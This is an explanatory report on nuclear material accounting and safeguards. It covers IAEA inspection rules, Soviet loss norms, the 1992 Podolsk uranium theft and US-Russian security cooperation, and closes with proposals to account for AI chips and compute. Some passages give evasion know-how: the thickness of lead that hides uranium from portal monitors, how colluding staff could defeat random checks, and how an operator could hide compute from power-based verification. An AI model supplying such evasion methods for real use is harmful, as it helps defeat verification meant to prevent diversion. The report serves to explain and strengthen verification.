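INFCIRC/153 limits this disclosure in several ways. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs and must protect confidential information. It may not pass on what it learns to other governments, and may share the details internally only with its Board and with staff who need them. If a plant's design is particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the State's premises without taking copies. A State can also ask for a special balance area around a process that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure the material going in and out without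 seeing how the process works.

Inspectors don't need everything that a plant keeps secret. They can check a balance without knowing how many guards are on duty or how quickly they respond to an alarm. The conflict is harder to avoid in two situations:

- **Shipments abroad.** A State must normally notify the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares more than 1 kg of plutonium for export. The notice includes the place and date of preparation and the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival. Security staff usually classify such details, and Johnston and Maerli describe the question of what to tell foreign inspectors about transport as largely unresolved.
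- **Weaknesses at the plant.** A State must report without delay if it believes that material above an agreed limit may have been lost. It must also do so if an unexpected change in the containment, such as a hole in a vault wall, has made unauthorised removal possible. It may therefore have to describe a weakness before anyone has repaired it.

A plant can hide the alarm threshold of its portal monitor from its workers, but inspectors can't depend on keeping the design of their equipment secret from a State. The State can insist on understanding and approving any device they bring in, because the device might be unsafe or contain a hidden transmitter. Inspectors can still keep secret the markings inside a seal and which cans they will check.

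### When the staff and the State act together

Suppose the government orders the invented plant to hand over 8.4 kg of plutonium, held in seven of the workshop's 100 cans. Staff replace those cans with seven cans of uranium oxide that have the same weights and numbers and fresh plant seals. Everyone at the plant who knows about the exchange cooperates.

| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Both people have the same orders |
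| Guards and portal monitor | The guards let the truck through |
| Plant seals and random checks | Staff issue new seals and record that they found nothing wrong |
| Ledger and national reports | They list 100 full cans, as before |
| IAEA seals | They reveal the exchange unless the State can copy or reopen them |
| Measurements by inspectors | They reveal the exchange if inspectors choose a false can and their instrument is genuine |

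A random check of 35 cans would again have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a neutron counter would show that the can held no plutonium. But if the staff learned in advance which cans would be checked, they could make sure all 35 were genuine, and the chance of detection would fall to zero. It would also be zero if the inspectors borrowed a counter that the staff had altered to show the expected figure.

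The government could instead borrow seven full cans from another plant for the inspection. INFCIRC/153 entitles it to at least 24 hours' notice of most routine inspections at a plutonium plant, but the IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice, which leaves less time to move cans. If inspectors had sealed the original cans, the borrowed ones would lack the right seals.

If the plutonium came from abroad, the exporting State should have notified the IAEA of the shipment. The importing State would then need the exporter's help to hide the cans by leaving them out of its accounts.

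The inspectors' check would work the same way if the plant's manager and a few corrupt officials had sold the plutonium without the government's knowledge. The IAEA does not have to prove who took it or why, because INFCIRC/153 covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well as diversion to weapons. This partly answers Lyman's worry about adversaries who fall between the two categories, though it would help little in practice if the inspection came a month after the sale.

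### What to share and what to keep independent

The plant and the IAEA can share measurements, item numbers and records. Only the plant's staff handle every can, and a second complete set of measurements would be expensive and interrupt production. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of the State's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. It also lets inspectors test the shared figures, for example by obtaining a duplicate sample for another laboratory. A State can still put a false figure in the shared records, but it risks inspectors checking that figure.

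Inspectors need to choose their own samples and control authentication, the process of establishing that a seal, sample or reading is genuine. Without control of both, they would only be repeating the State's claims. The IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator at Rokkasho, which makes authentication harder.

The plant and the IAEA should also judge the results separately, because they have different reasons to act on the same number. The IAEA might reasonably accept a MUF of 1.8 kg, which is below the workshop's alarm threshold, but a plant manager who has other signs of theft should keep looking. Johnston and Maerli also describe a difference in incentives. A security supervisor who hears about a problem may see it as criticism of the department, while inspectors earn praise for finding one. But inspectors need stronger evidence before they report a violation, because accusing a government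 has political consequences.

Independence matters within the State too. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA is to consider whether a plant's operator is independent of the national accounting authority when it decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect the plant. A government therefore has a practical reason to keep the two separate, since a more credible national system can mean fewer inspections.

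Workers at the plant can still do some of the handling for the inspectors. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories, considers Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel. Someone would have to seal casks at one site and remove the seals at another about once a day for decades. The IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator that did both could open a cask on the way and replace the seal, and nobody could check the fuel again once it was underground. Under this rule, an inspector would have to be permanently present at one of the two sites. Sandia proposes developing seals that the operator could apply, verify and remove with the IAEA's approval. Inspectors could leave the daily work to the operator, provided the IAEA could tell from the seals whether anyone had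 opened a cask.

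## What went wrong when Soviet plants kept accounts without measuring?

Soviet plants kept detailed accounts too, but officials designed them to track production costs and compare output with the plan. Managers could use them to show that a plant had delivered the required amount, but not to find out whether plutonium or enriched uranium was missing.

### Named custodians and allowed losses

*Developing a nuclear material control and accounting system in Russia* (Kovchegin, 2013) explains how the accounts worked. When material arrived at a plant, managers made one named employee responsible for it. That employee carried out one step of the process, then handed the material and the responsibility for it to the person in charge of the next step. Each step had a norm for "irretrievable losses", the amount that staff could lose there without explaining it.

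Suppose 10 kg of high-enriched uranium goes through three steps with loss norms of 1%, 0.5% and 1.5%, which add up to 300 g. If 9.75 kg comes out, the 250 g loss is within the norms, so staff write it off without measuring the waste or checking the equipment for hold-up. Because they calculated the loss by subtraction, they can't tell whether the 250 g was stolen or is dust in the filters.

The 10 kg might not be a measurement either. Jessica Stern, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, interviewed Russian nuclear officials in November 1995. Stern (1996), in *U.S. Assistance Programs for Improving MPC&A in the Former Soviet Union*, reports that plants as a rule measured what they produced but not the material they started with. (MPC&A is the American abbreviation for material protection, control and accounting.)

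Plants usually took an inventory once a year and filled in one form for the finance ministry and another for the nuclear ministry. According to Kovchegin, staff relied on the documents that accompanied each product instead of measuring it again, and the most important figure was its monetary value. They checked mass and isotopic composition mainly to confirm that the product met its specification. Such accounting is adequate for fuel assemblies but not for powders and solutions, because it makes no allowance for measurement error.

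An official at Minatom, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, compared the norms to a rule for drivers who delivered vodka. The finance ministry let each driver arrive a fixed number of bottles short, based on the average loss per truckload. The official was sure that the drivers broke nothing and kept the allowed bottles for themselves.

### Why the system seemed sufficient

Soviet authorities protected nuclear material mainly by isolating it and the people who worked with it. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994) describes the ten closed cities that held the most sensitive material. Each had from about 45,000 to more than 100,000 inhabitants, and a guarded fence enclosed its farms, shops, schools and hospitals as well as the plants. Very few residents could travel, and when one member of a family did, others had to stay behind.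 Many delivery drivers had to stop at the boundary and give their trucks to drivers who worked only inside.

State security services also watched nuclear workers closely, which in Kovchegin's view made up for some of the weakness in the accounts. A worker who stole plutonium would have struggled to find a buyer. Bukharin and Hunt (1994) write in *The U.S.-Russian HEU Agreement* that the Soviet Union worried only about espionage because nobody had an economic motive to steal. A Minatom official told Stern that nobody had even considered that workers might steal.

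Russian experts told the embassy that their security had worked almost flawlessly for more than 40 years. That claim is hard to assess, because a plant that doesn't measure its losses wouldn't notice a small theft. But the lack of buyers did protect the material, and that protection weakened when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. By late 1994 nuclear workers' pay was low and often months late, and supply trucks seemed to drive in and out of the closed cities fairly freely.

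Good accounts would have mattered more in these conditions, but the embassy called Russian accounting procedures "almost non-existent". Plants kept stacks of shipping and receiving documents that nobody could reconcile with the occasional inventory. A visiting Euratom official had surveyed six organisations that claimed to have accounting systems, and found that all six systems were different and none could produce reliable running totals.

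### Norms and unrecorded surpluses

If workers lost less material than the norm allowed, the plant had some left over that it could record as lost. Managers had a reason to keep this surplus, because they could use it to meet a production quota in a bad year.

A senior member of President Yeltsin's National Security Council staff told Stern that plants often made extra plutonium for this purpose, and that as much as 10% of production might never have entered the accounts. The National Academies, which advise the US government, also mention reports that some plants kept material "off the books" to be sure of meeting quotas.

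The 10% figure comes from a single unnamed official and is much more than the loss norms alone could have provided. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) gives the norms at Mayak, a large plutonium plant in the Urals, as 0.08% to 0.85%. Mytsykov was an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor and drew on the prosecutor's inspections. If staff could write off 0.85% but lost only 0.08%, they would have 7.7 kg left over from every tonne of plutonium, nearly one significant quantity. To build a 10% reserve, managers would also have had to under-report what the plant produced. Some plants probably did keep reserves, but neither Stern nor Mytsykov names a plant where anyone found and weighed them.

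An unrecorded reserve is dangerous even if the plant later adopts measured accounts. Suppose a plant has 100 kg of plutonium on its books and another 5 kg in unrecorded cans. If a worker steals 3 kg from those cans, staff will still find the full 100 kg at the next inventory. A manager could also use the reserve to replace plutonium stolen from the recorded stock. Neither theft would add to the MUF.

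### The theft at Podolsk

Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, an industrial town south of Moscow. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* says he had worked there for more than 25 years. He weighed high-enriched uranium, recorded it and gave it out to research teams.

Smirnov described the theft in a 1996 interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. In 1992 prices were rising much faster than his salary, and he panicked. He read in a newspaper that several people had stolen 1,200 g of uranium, and decided to do the same.

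From May to September he waited until his colleagues were out of the room, often on a smoking break, and filled a small sample vial with uranium powder. He wiped the vial clean, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and carried it out in his bag. At home he emptied it into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the vial and the paper back to the plant and threw them in with the waste for burning.

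Investigators later found 1,538 g of uranium enriched to 90%, which contained at most 1.4 kg of uranium-235, about one eighteenth of a significant quantity. Smirnov said that each vial held about 60 g, which fits Camp's count of 25 to 30 removals. But Bukharin (1998), in *Securing Russia's HEU Stocks*, says that he took 25 to 30 g at a time. That would have required more than 50 removals, so Bukharin may have confused the number of removals with the weight of each.

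Smirnov stopped stealing uranium when he had more than the 1,200 g mentioned in the article and could no longer stand the strain. He hoped to get at most $500, about two years' salary, to buy a refrigerator and a stove and renovate his apartment. On 9 October 1992 he packed the uranium in containers wrapped in lead sheet and set off for Moscow, where he planned to leave the containers in a station locker while he looked for a buyer.

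At Podolsk station Smirnov stopped to talk to some neighbours. Police wanted the neighbours for stealing batteries from the factory where they worked, and detained Smirnov with them. The officers noticed the lead, and he told them what was inside. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports instead that police arrested Smirnov because they suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) attributes the arrest to an unrelated investigation, as Smirnov does. The police were not looking for uranium in either version. In March 1993 a court gave him three years' probation, although PBS reports that he could have received up to ten years in prison.

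### Why the accounts raised no alarm

Smirnov put the loss norm at about 3%. He thought he could take about 1% a month without anyone noticing by collecting material that would otherwise have spilled. Bukharin puts Luch's inventories and throughput of highly enriched uranium at about 100 kg. Under a 3% norm, staff could write off 3 kg of that, twice as much as Smirnov stole.

Smirnov was also well placed to hide the theft because he was in charge of weighing and inventorying uranium waste, according to PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*. The stolen uranium passed as a normal processing loss. Smirnov said that after the police recovered the uranium, Luch could not add it to its totals and so didn't know what to do with it.

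A measured balance might have revealed the loss. Suppose Luch had measured a throughput of 100 kg and set its alarm for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an overall measurement error of 0.5%, a loss of 1.5 kg would have triggered the alarm about nine times in ten. With an error of 1%, the loss would have triggered it less than half the time. In either case, the alarm would have come only at the next inventory. A general in Russia's foreign intelligence service told Stern that no accounting system can detect the loss of less than 1% of an inventory. Some systems can, but he was right that plants also need other controls.

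Camp notes that Luch let Smirnov work with the uranium alone and had no remote surveillance, radiation monitors or security checks at the exit. Bukharin and Hunt estimate that a typical portal monitor would detect about 10 g of unshielded high-enriched uranium metal in unfavourable conditions, so one would probably have detected an unshielded vial.

A better-informed thief could have defeated the monitor with lead shielding. Bukharin and Hunt calculate that 1.6 mm of lead could hide up to about 300 g of the metal. This shield would weigh only about 60 g, and a metal detector might miss less than 100 g of solid lead. A second person in the room would have been harder to get around, provided that person never left Smirnov alone there, even for a smoking break.

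Luch was slow to improve its records. According to Mytsykov, a 1994 analysis found that one of its stores held finished uranium in unmarked containers and that staff measured enriched uranium only at the end of the whole process.

### Other thefts, confirmed and reported

In November 1993 thieves took 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20% from the Sevmorput naval shipyard in northern Russia. Seven months later a suspect's brother asked a colleague to help him find a buyer, and the colleague informed the authorities. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, reports that a court sentenced the two main thieves to three and a half years in prison. (The NIS are the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.)

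A case in St Petersburg is less certain. Russia told the IAEA that it had arrested three people in 1994 with 3.05 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Potter and Sokova found no corroboration and no report of a prosecution, and some Russian analysts and journalists suspect that officials invented or altered the case. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium*, which seems to describe the same arrests, reports that the authorities accused an employee of a fuel plant near Elektrostal of stealing 2 kg in 1992 and sending his son to sell it. The amounts differ, and the newspaper also relied on Russian officials, so it does not independently confirm the case.

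Potter and Sokova list ten cases from 1992 to 1995 that involved plutonium or high-enriched uranium. Undercover agents, informers or chance searches exposed most of them, and there is no clear sign that a material balance exposed any. Some thefts involved no enriched material. At Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory, a storekeeper stole 5.5 kg of unenriched uranium, along with platinum and other metals. Mytsykov says investigators could not establish any shortage or surplus because no one had ever taken an inventory of the store.

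Even a simple list can help. In 1997, inspectors reached an institute at Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, and could not find about 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium listed in a 1992 inventory. Because of the inventory, they knew what was missing, though not who had taken it or when.

Nobody has a reliable total for these thefts. In 1999 one Minatom official spoke of 52 thefts of nuclear material, and a year later a deputy minister put the number of attempts at 23 or more over ten years. At other times Russian officials denied that any weapons-usable material had been stolen.

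### American money and Russian suspicion

On 2 September 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to spend up to $10 million of American money on protection, control and accounting. According to Stern, Russia then offered the Americans access only to production lines for low-enriched uranium, which was not the material they were worried about. Many Russian officials suspected that the United States wanted to collect intelligence on their weapons programme, and they did not want foreigners to see the broken fences at some of the sites.

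In January 1995 Russia agreed to let Americans into sites with weapons-usable material, and the United States added $20 million. But Russia repeatedly refused to let them carry out the surveys they needed before installing anything. By June, the United States had spent only about $1.5 million of the $30 million. Within two months of the two governments settling the dispute, American experts had surveyed all five of the agreed sites.

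Scientists at American and Russian laboratories worked faster by signing contracts directly with each other. Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow held 70 kg of high-enriched uranium. Its fence was damaged, and nothing stopped staff from carrying the uranium out. Within two months the scientists had repaired the fence and installed cameras and portal monitors. At Obninsk, a research institute southwest of Moscow, workers could easily have pocketed any of the thousands of small plutonium and uranium disks. The scientists began an inventory there, recording the location, mass and isotopic composition of each disk.

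Russian scientists could choose Russian or American equipment, which helped overcome the suspicion. In *The Experience of Russia and the United States in Cooperation*, Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin attribute the programme's success to both countries' urgent interest in it. All three worked at Kurchatov, one of the main beneficiaries, so they were not neutral.

According to Ewell, the programme's annual budget rose from $11 million in 1994 to $137 million in 1998, when it covered 53 sites in eight countries. Some plants replaced handwritten ledgers with computer networks. The US Department of Energy had planned to finish the first improvements at every site with weapons-usable material by 2002, but the National Academies called that schedule "completely unrealistic".

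### Who should run the national accounts?

Russia also had to decide who would collect the figures from the plants. In September 1994 President Yeltsin ordered the government to develop a State system of accounting and control. On 13 January 1995 a government resolution gave the job to the nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, in consultation with other agencies.

According to Stern, Gosatomnadzor could not make the organisations that held the material, Minatom and the Ministry of Defence, comply with its rules, and in July 1995 Yeltsin removed its authority over military sites. That October Gosatomnadzor asked the United States to help design a national accounting database. But Kovchegin credits Rosatom, the State corporation that succeeded Minatom, with setting up the Federal Information System in 1996. Plants report changes in their inventories to this system, which passes the data to federal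 authorities.

The industry won control of the national accounts, while the regulator continued to inspect and license plants. Rosatom controls most of the plants and runs the system that collects their figures, so the national accounts are not independent of the operators. Civil and military material also have separate accounts, and Kovchegin could not find detailed public rules on how the two relate.

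### From allowed losses to measured balances

Russia had little experience of measured accounts. From 1985 the Soviet Union let the IAEA apply safeguards at two reactors, and their staff built accounting systems that met the IAEA's standards. But reactor staff mostly count fuel, so they gained little practice with powders and solutions. Ten years later, a Minatom official told Stern that nobody in Russia knew how to conduct a thorough inventory of all its nuclear material because nobody had ever done it. Even a good first inventory could not reveal earlier thefts, because staff had no reliable older figure to compare it with.

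Russia's main accounting rules for civil material, known by the Russian acronym OPUK, appeared in 2001, with revisions in 2005 and 2012. The regulator can withdraw a plant's licence for breaking them. Kovchegin lists several improvements in the 2012 version:

- Every site must have a department or other unit responsible for accounting and control.
- Staff must correct the books to match the physical inventory.
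- The most attractive materials must have seals with unique identifiers.
- Two people must be present for certain work with nuclear material.

Correcting the books is a basic step in measured accounting, yet the rules made it explicit only 18 years after Yeltsin's decree. The rules also required a statistical analysis after each inventory but set no criteria for judging the result. They did not require plants to look for trends across several inventories, which could reveal a theft spread over a long period. Kovchegin thought that Russian plants probably still needed dozens of measurement methods. He judged that the rules only partly addressed measurement uncertainty and unmeasured losses, both of which Soviet norms had hidden.

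Plants also need to measure material that is less attractive to thieves. *Importance of Material Balances and Their Statistical Evaluation*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, points out that a thief may steal attractive material that staff have separated from poorly measured stock. If nobody knows how much went into the process, the accounts can't easily show that too little came out.

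Measured accounts would not have been enough at Russia's largest plants. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. Bukharin and Hunt estimated that ordinary accounting at the diluting plant would probably miss a loss of 150 kg a year, more than five significant quantities. They recommended dividing the plant into small control units and tightening checks on people and containers leaving it.

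### Access, upkeep and the end of cooperation

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the American programme repeatedly. In February 2001, its report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* said that the Department of Energy was improving security for 192 tonnes of weapons-usable material in Russia, but that Russian secrecy was still delaying work on several hundred tonnes more at sensitive sites. The department expected to finish in 2020 at a total cost of about $2.2 billion. GAO found that the department had no way to check continuously whether the installed systems were working.

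Spending figures for the programme are hard to compare. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) says that the Departments of Defense and Energy had committed more than $1.8 billion since 1992, but that sum also covered warheads and sites with biological or chemical weapons material. None of these totals separates spending on accounting from spending on fences and alarms.

Later audits focused increasingly on what would happen when American money ran out. Equipment needs spare parts and calibration, and staff must keep using it without supervision. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found progress but said it was uncertain whether the American-funded systems would be maintained in the long term. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) reported considerable progress at plants and warhead sites but questioned whether Russia's leaders were committed to continuing the cooperation.

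Most of the cooperation ended in late 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. According to a summary of GAO's later review in HSToday, an American trade publication, many sites had modern fences, cameras and equipment to track and account for nuclear material, but some planned work was unfinished. Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their own systems.

That is weaker evidence about Russian practice today. Kovchegin described the rules as they stood in 2013, and the American teams lost their regular access in 2014. Outsiders have few other ways to check. The IAEA inspects only facilities that it selects from Russia's voluntary list, and Potter and Sokova reported in 2002 that Gosatomnadzor's annual reports on accounting violations were no longer public. Russian plants may have kept up or improved their measurements since 2014. A foreign reader can compare the published rules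 with the Soviet norms, but the rules don't show whether anyone at a plant like Luch now measures the waste.

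## Can AI chips and computation be counted like nuclear material?

Some researchers and lawmakers want AI companies to account for their chips, and the calculations those chips perform, much as nuclear plants account for plutonium. The chips are easier to account for because each is a solid object with a serial number, which an inspector can count like a sealed can. Computation is more like the solution in a reprocessing plant, because someone has to measure it as it flows through.

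Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the processing capacity "compute". If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, European Union regulators presume that the model has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must assess its risks and report serious incidents. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules rely on the companies' own figures. Neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check them.

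Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, explain why chips are better to track than the data, algorithms or electricity that AI developers also need. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses. High-end AI chips have few uses outside large computing projects, and housing thousands of them takes a large building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also makes finding the chips its first goal. Its other two goals are to check that known chips are not training a very large model and that the results of a model's tests are genuine.

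### A register of chips

The manufacturer would enter each chip in a register as it left the factory. Later entries would record every sale, the data centre where the owner installed the chip, and its destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier check this chain of custody by inspecting random samples of chips throughout their lives. Buyers of small quantities might be exempt, but that would need care because 1,000 buyers with ten chips each would together have as many chips as a large data centre.

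The opening balance would be exact for new chips. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to count, because someone would have to find out who owns them now and where they are. Russia had a similar problem with its first measured inventory of nuclear material.

The sampling formula that plants use to look for stolen containers also works for chips. Suppose a register lists 4 million chips and someone has diverted 10,000 of them. Nvidia, the leading American designer, shipped roughly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to one estimate. If inspectors pick about 1,200 entries at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

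This works well only if owners record the chips they throw away. If they had scrapped 1% of the 4 million without recording it, the sample would include about 12 scrapped chips and three diverted ones, and inspectors would have to investigate all 15. Unrecorded scrap would then hide a diversion, just as unmeasured waste does in a nuclear plant.

Inspectors also need to know that a chip is the one listed in the register. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to copy than a serial number on a label, and the chip can use the key to sign a random message from the inspector. But someone who extracted the key could make another device give the same answer. Baker and colleagues report that hardware security features have a mixed record at best, and that researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated those of leading companies.

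In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. As the equivalent of the physical inventory listing, she proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" in which a data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. She rates the idea as conceptually sound but low in feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand such a report. She considers a public database of news, shipping records and company announcements much more feasible, since nobody needs permission to build one.

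Krawec's low rating therefore reflects a lack of authority, and counting the hardware should be fairly simple. A national government could require the same list from companies under its jurisdiction. The list alone would not be a complete account, because inspectors would have to compare it with the manufacturer's sales records to find out how many chips should be there.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, estimates that the direct costs of chip inspections, including interruptions to data centres, would be lower than or roughly similar to those that States accept for nuclear inspections. This rough estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centres and assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules.

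Baker also found that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear plants, including in Iraq. A chip register would similarly miss chips that were never entered or that their owner falsely reported destroyed. Inspectors could count every chip in every declared data centre without learning about a secret one. They would need other evidence to find it, such as satellite images, suppliers' records or a tip from someone who helped build it.

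### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most about 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Peninsular Malaysia, but not in mainland China.

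A slow answer is less informative, because a busy network can delay even a message sent from nearby. PC Gamer doubts that the method can do more than identify the country. That may be enough for export controls, but an inspector looking for a particular building would need other evidence.

The software is part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 to help customers manage their data centres. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the software will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.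 Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 2.5% of the estimated number Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Customers install the software themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. The tool is therefore most useful when a chip that used to report its location stops reporting. Even then, someone has to visit the data centre to find out whether the chip has failed, is in storage or has left the country.

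### How many chips have gone missing?

The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers can make a lot of money by evading the ban. Outside China, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000. In October 2026, one such rack reportedly sold in China for about $2.8 million, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*.

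Most public figures on chip smuggling are in dollars, and they measure different things. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian trade routes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The $4.6 billion is the total value of those purchases, not an estimate of smuggling.

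Other figures fall between these two. PC Gamer describes a $160 million smuggling operation that the US Justice Department shut down in late 2025, and a Financial Times report that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of that year. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight networks with transactions above $100 million each. These figures may overlap, so they can't be added together, and some are still allegations.

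At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips and $1 billion about 33,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because smuggled chips cost more and some of the money pays for the servers around them. But if one buyer had all 33,000 chips and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days.

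Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". Such a count could be good evidence, but Nvidia sold the chips and has a commercial interest in the result. An outside inspector would therefore want to compare the serial numbers with the sales records and choose some chips to see in person.

### Chip-tracking law

No American law yet requires chip tracking, but Congress is close to passing one. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, his version would have given companies six months to add location verification to export-controlled chips. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip.

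A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to vote on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically possible.

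Eastland describes the requirement in the current bill as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the "or" lets a company choose inventory monitoring, and the Commerce Department accepts the owner's own list of chips as monitoring, the requirement will be weaker than Cotton's original.

The Senate passed a separate bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information. The bill then went to the House. Informers also helped expose several of the nuclear thefts in Russia.

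### A balance for computation

A register shows who should have the chips, but not what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a data centre has performed and checking that its declared work accounts for nearly all of that computation. The unexplained remainder is equivalent to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accountancy.

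Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the verifier estimates that these ran at 40% of their maximum.

| Entry | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Estimated total | 10.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Declared: training a new model | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
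| Declared: running finished models for customers | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Declared: tests and failed runs | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| **Unaccounted for** | **0.5 × 10²⁴** |

If the 40% estimate could be off by five percentage points, the total could be off by 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The unaccounted-for 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well within that margin, so it is no reason to suspect the company. Even the full margin is only about an eighth of the European threshold.

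With 100,000 chips, the same five points amount to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the threshold. A company could train an undeclared model that large in a month, and the verifier could not distinguish the training from an error in the estimate. Inspectors have the same problem with plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

Detection is harder if five points is the standard deviation of the estimate rather than its outer limit. By the 3.3 sigma rule, the verifier could then reliably detect only undeclared runs of at least 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To detect a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 100,000 chips in a month, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.2 points or less.

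Putting a meter on every chip would reduce only the random error. If the verifier has misjudged how efficiently this type of chip does this type of work, the error is systematic, and more meters won't reduce it.

The computation balance has no opening or closing inventory, because nobody can store unused computation or measure it again later. When a nuclear plant's balance looks wrong, staff can reweigh the cans of material. But a verifier who suspects a hidden training run has only the records made at the time, so a gap in them may be impossible to repair.

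### Estimating how hard the chips worked

A chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this variation.

The simplest method is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran efficiently. The invented data centre had 7.2 million chip-hours in the month. If the verifier assumes a utilisation of 40%, the declared training run accounts for about 4.2 million of them. But if the company's engineers reached 50%, the run took only 3.3 million. The company could then have used the difference of more than 0.8 million chip-hours for undeclared work, enough for another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

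Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume high utilisation. An honest company that reached only 40% would then be unable to explain 0.8 million chip-hours. They suggest the verifier could help such a company run its chips more efficiently, which would balance the accounts and lower its electricity bill.

Another way is to measure the chips' electricity use and calculate how many operations that energy would allow. The result depends on the type of calculation, how much data moves in and out of memory, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

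A dishonest operator could exploit this dependence. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers and two kinds of work, A and B. Using the same amount of electricity, the first server can perform 100 operations of A or 200 of B, and the second 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator gives each server the work it does best, which produces 200 operations of each kind. It then declares that each server did the work it does worst, and shows the verifier 100 operations of each kind. The electricity readings match the declaration, but half the work is hidden. The verifier could refuse to accept such an inefficient arrangement.

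The verifier could also compare the pattern of electricity use and network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. It could learn the expected pattern by running the same work on chips it controls. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern the same.

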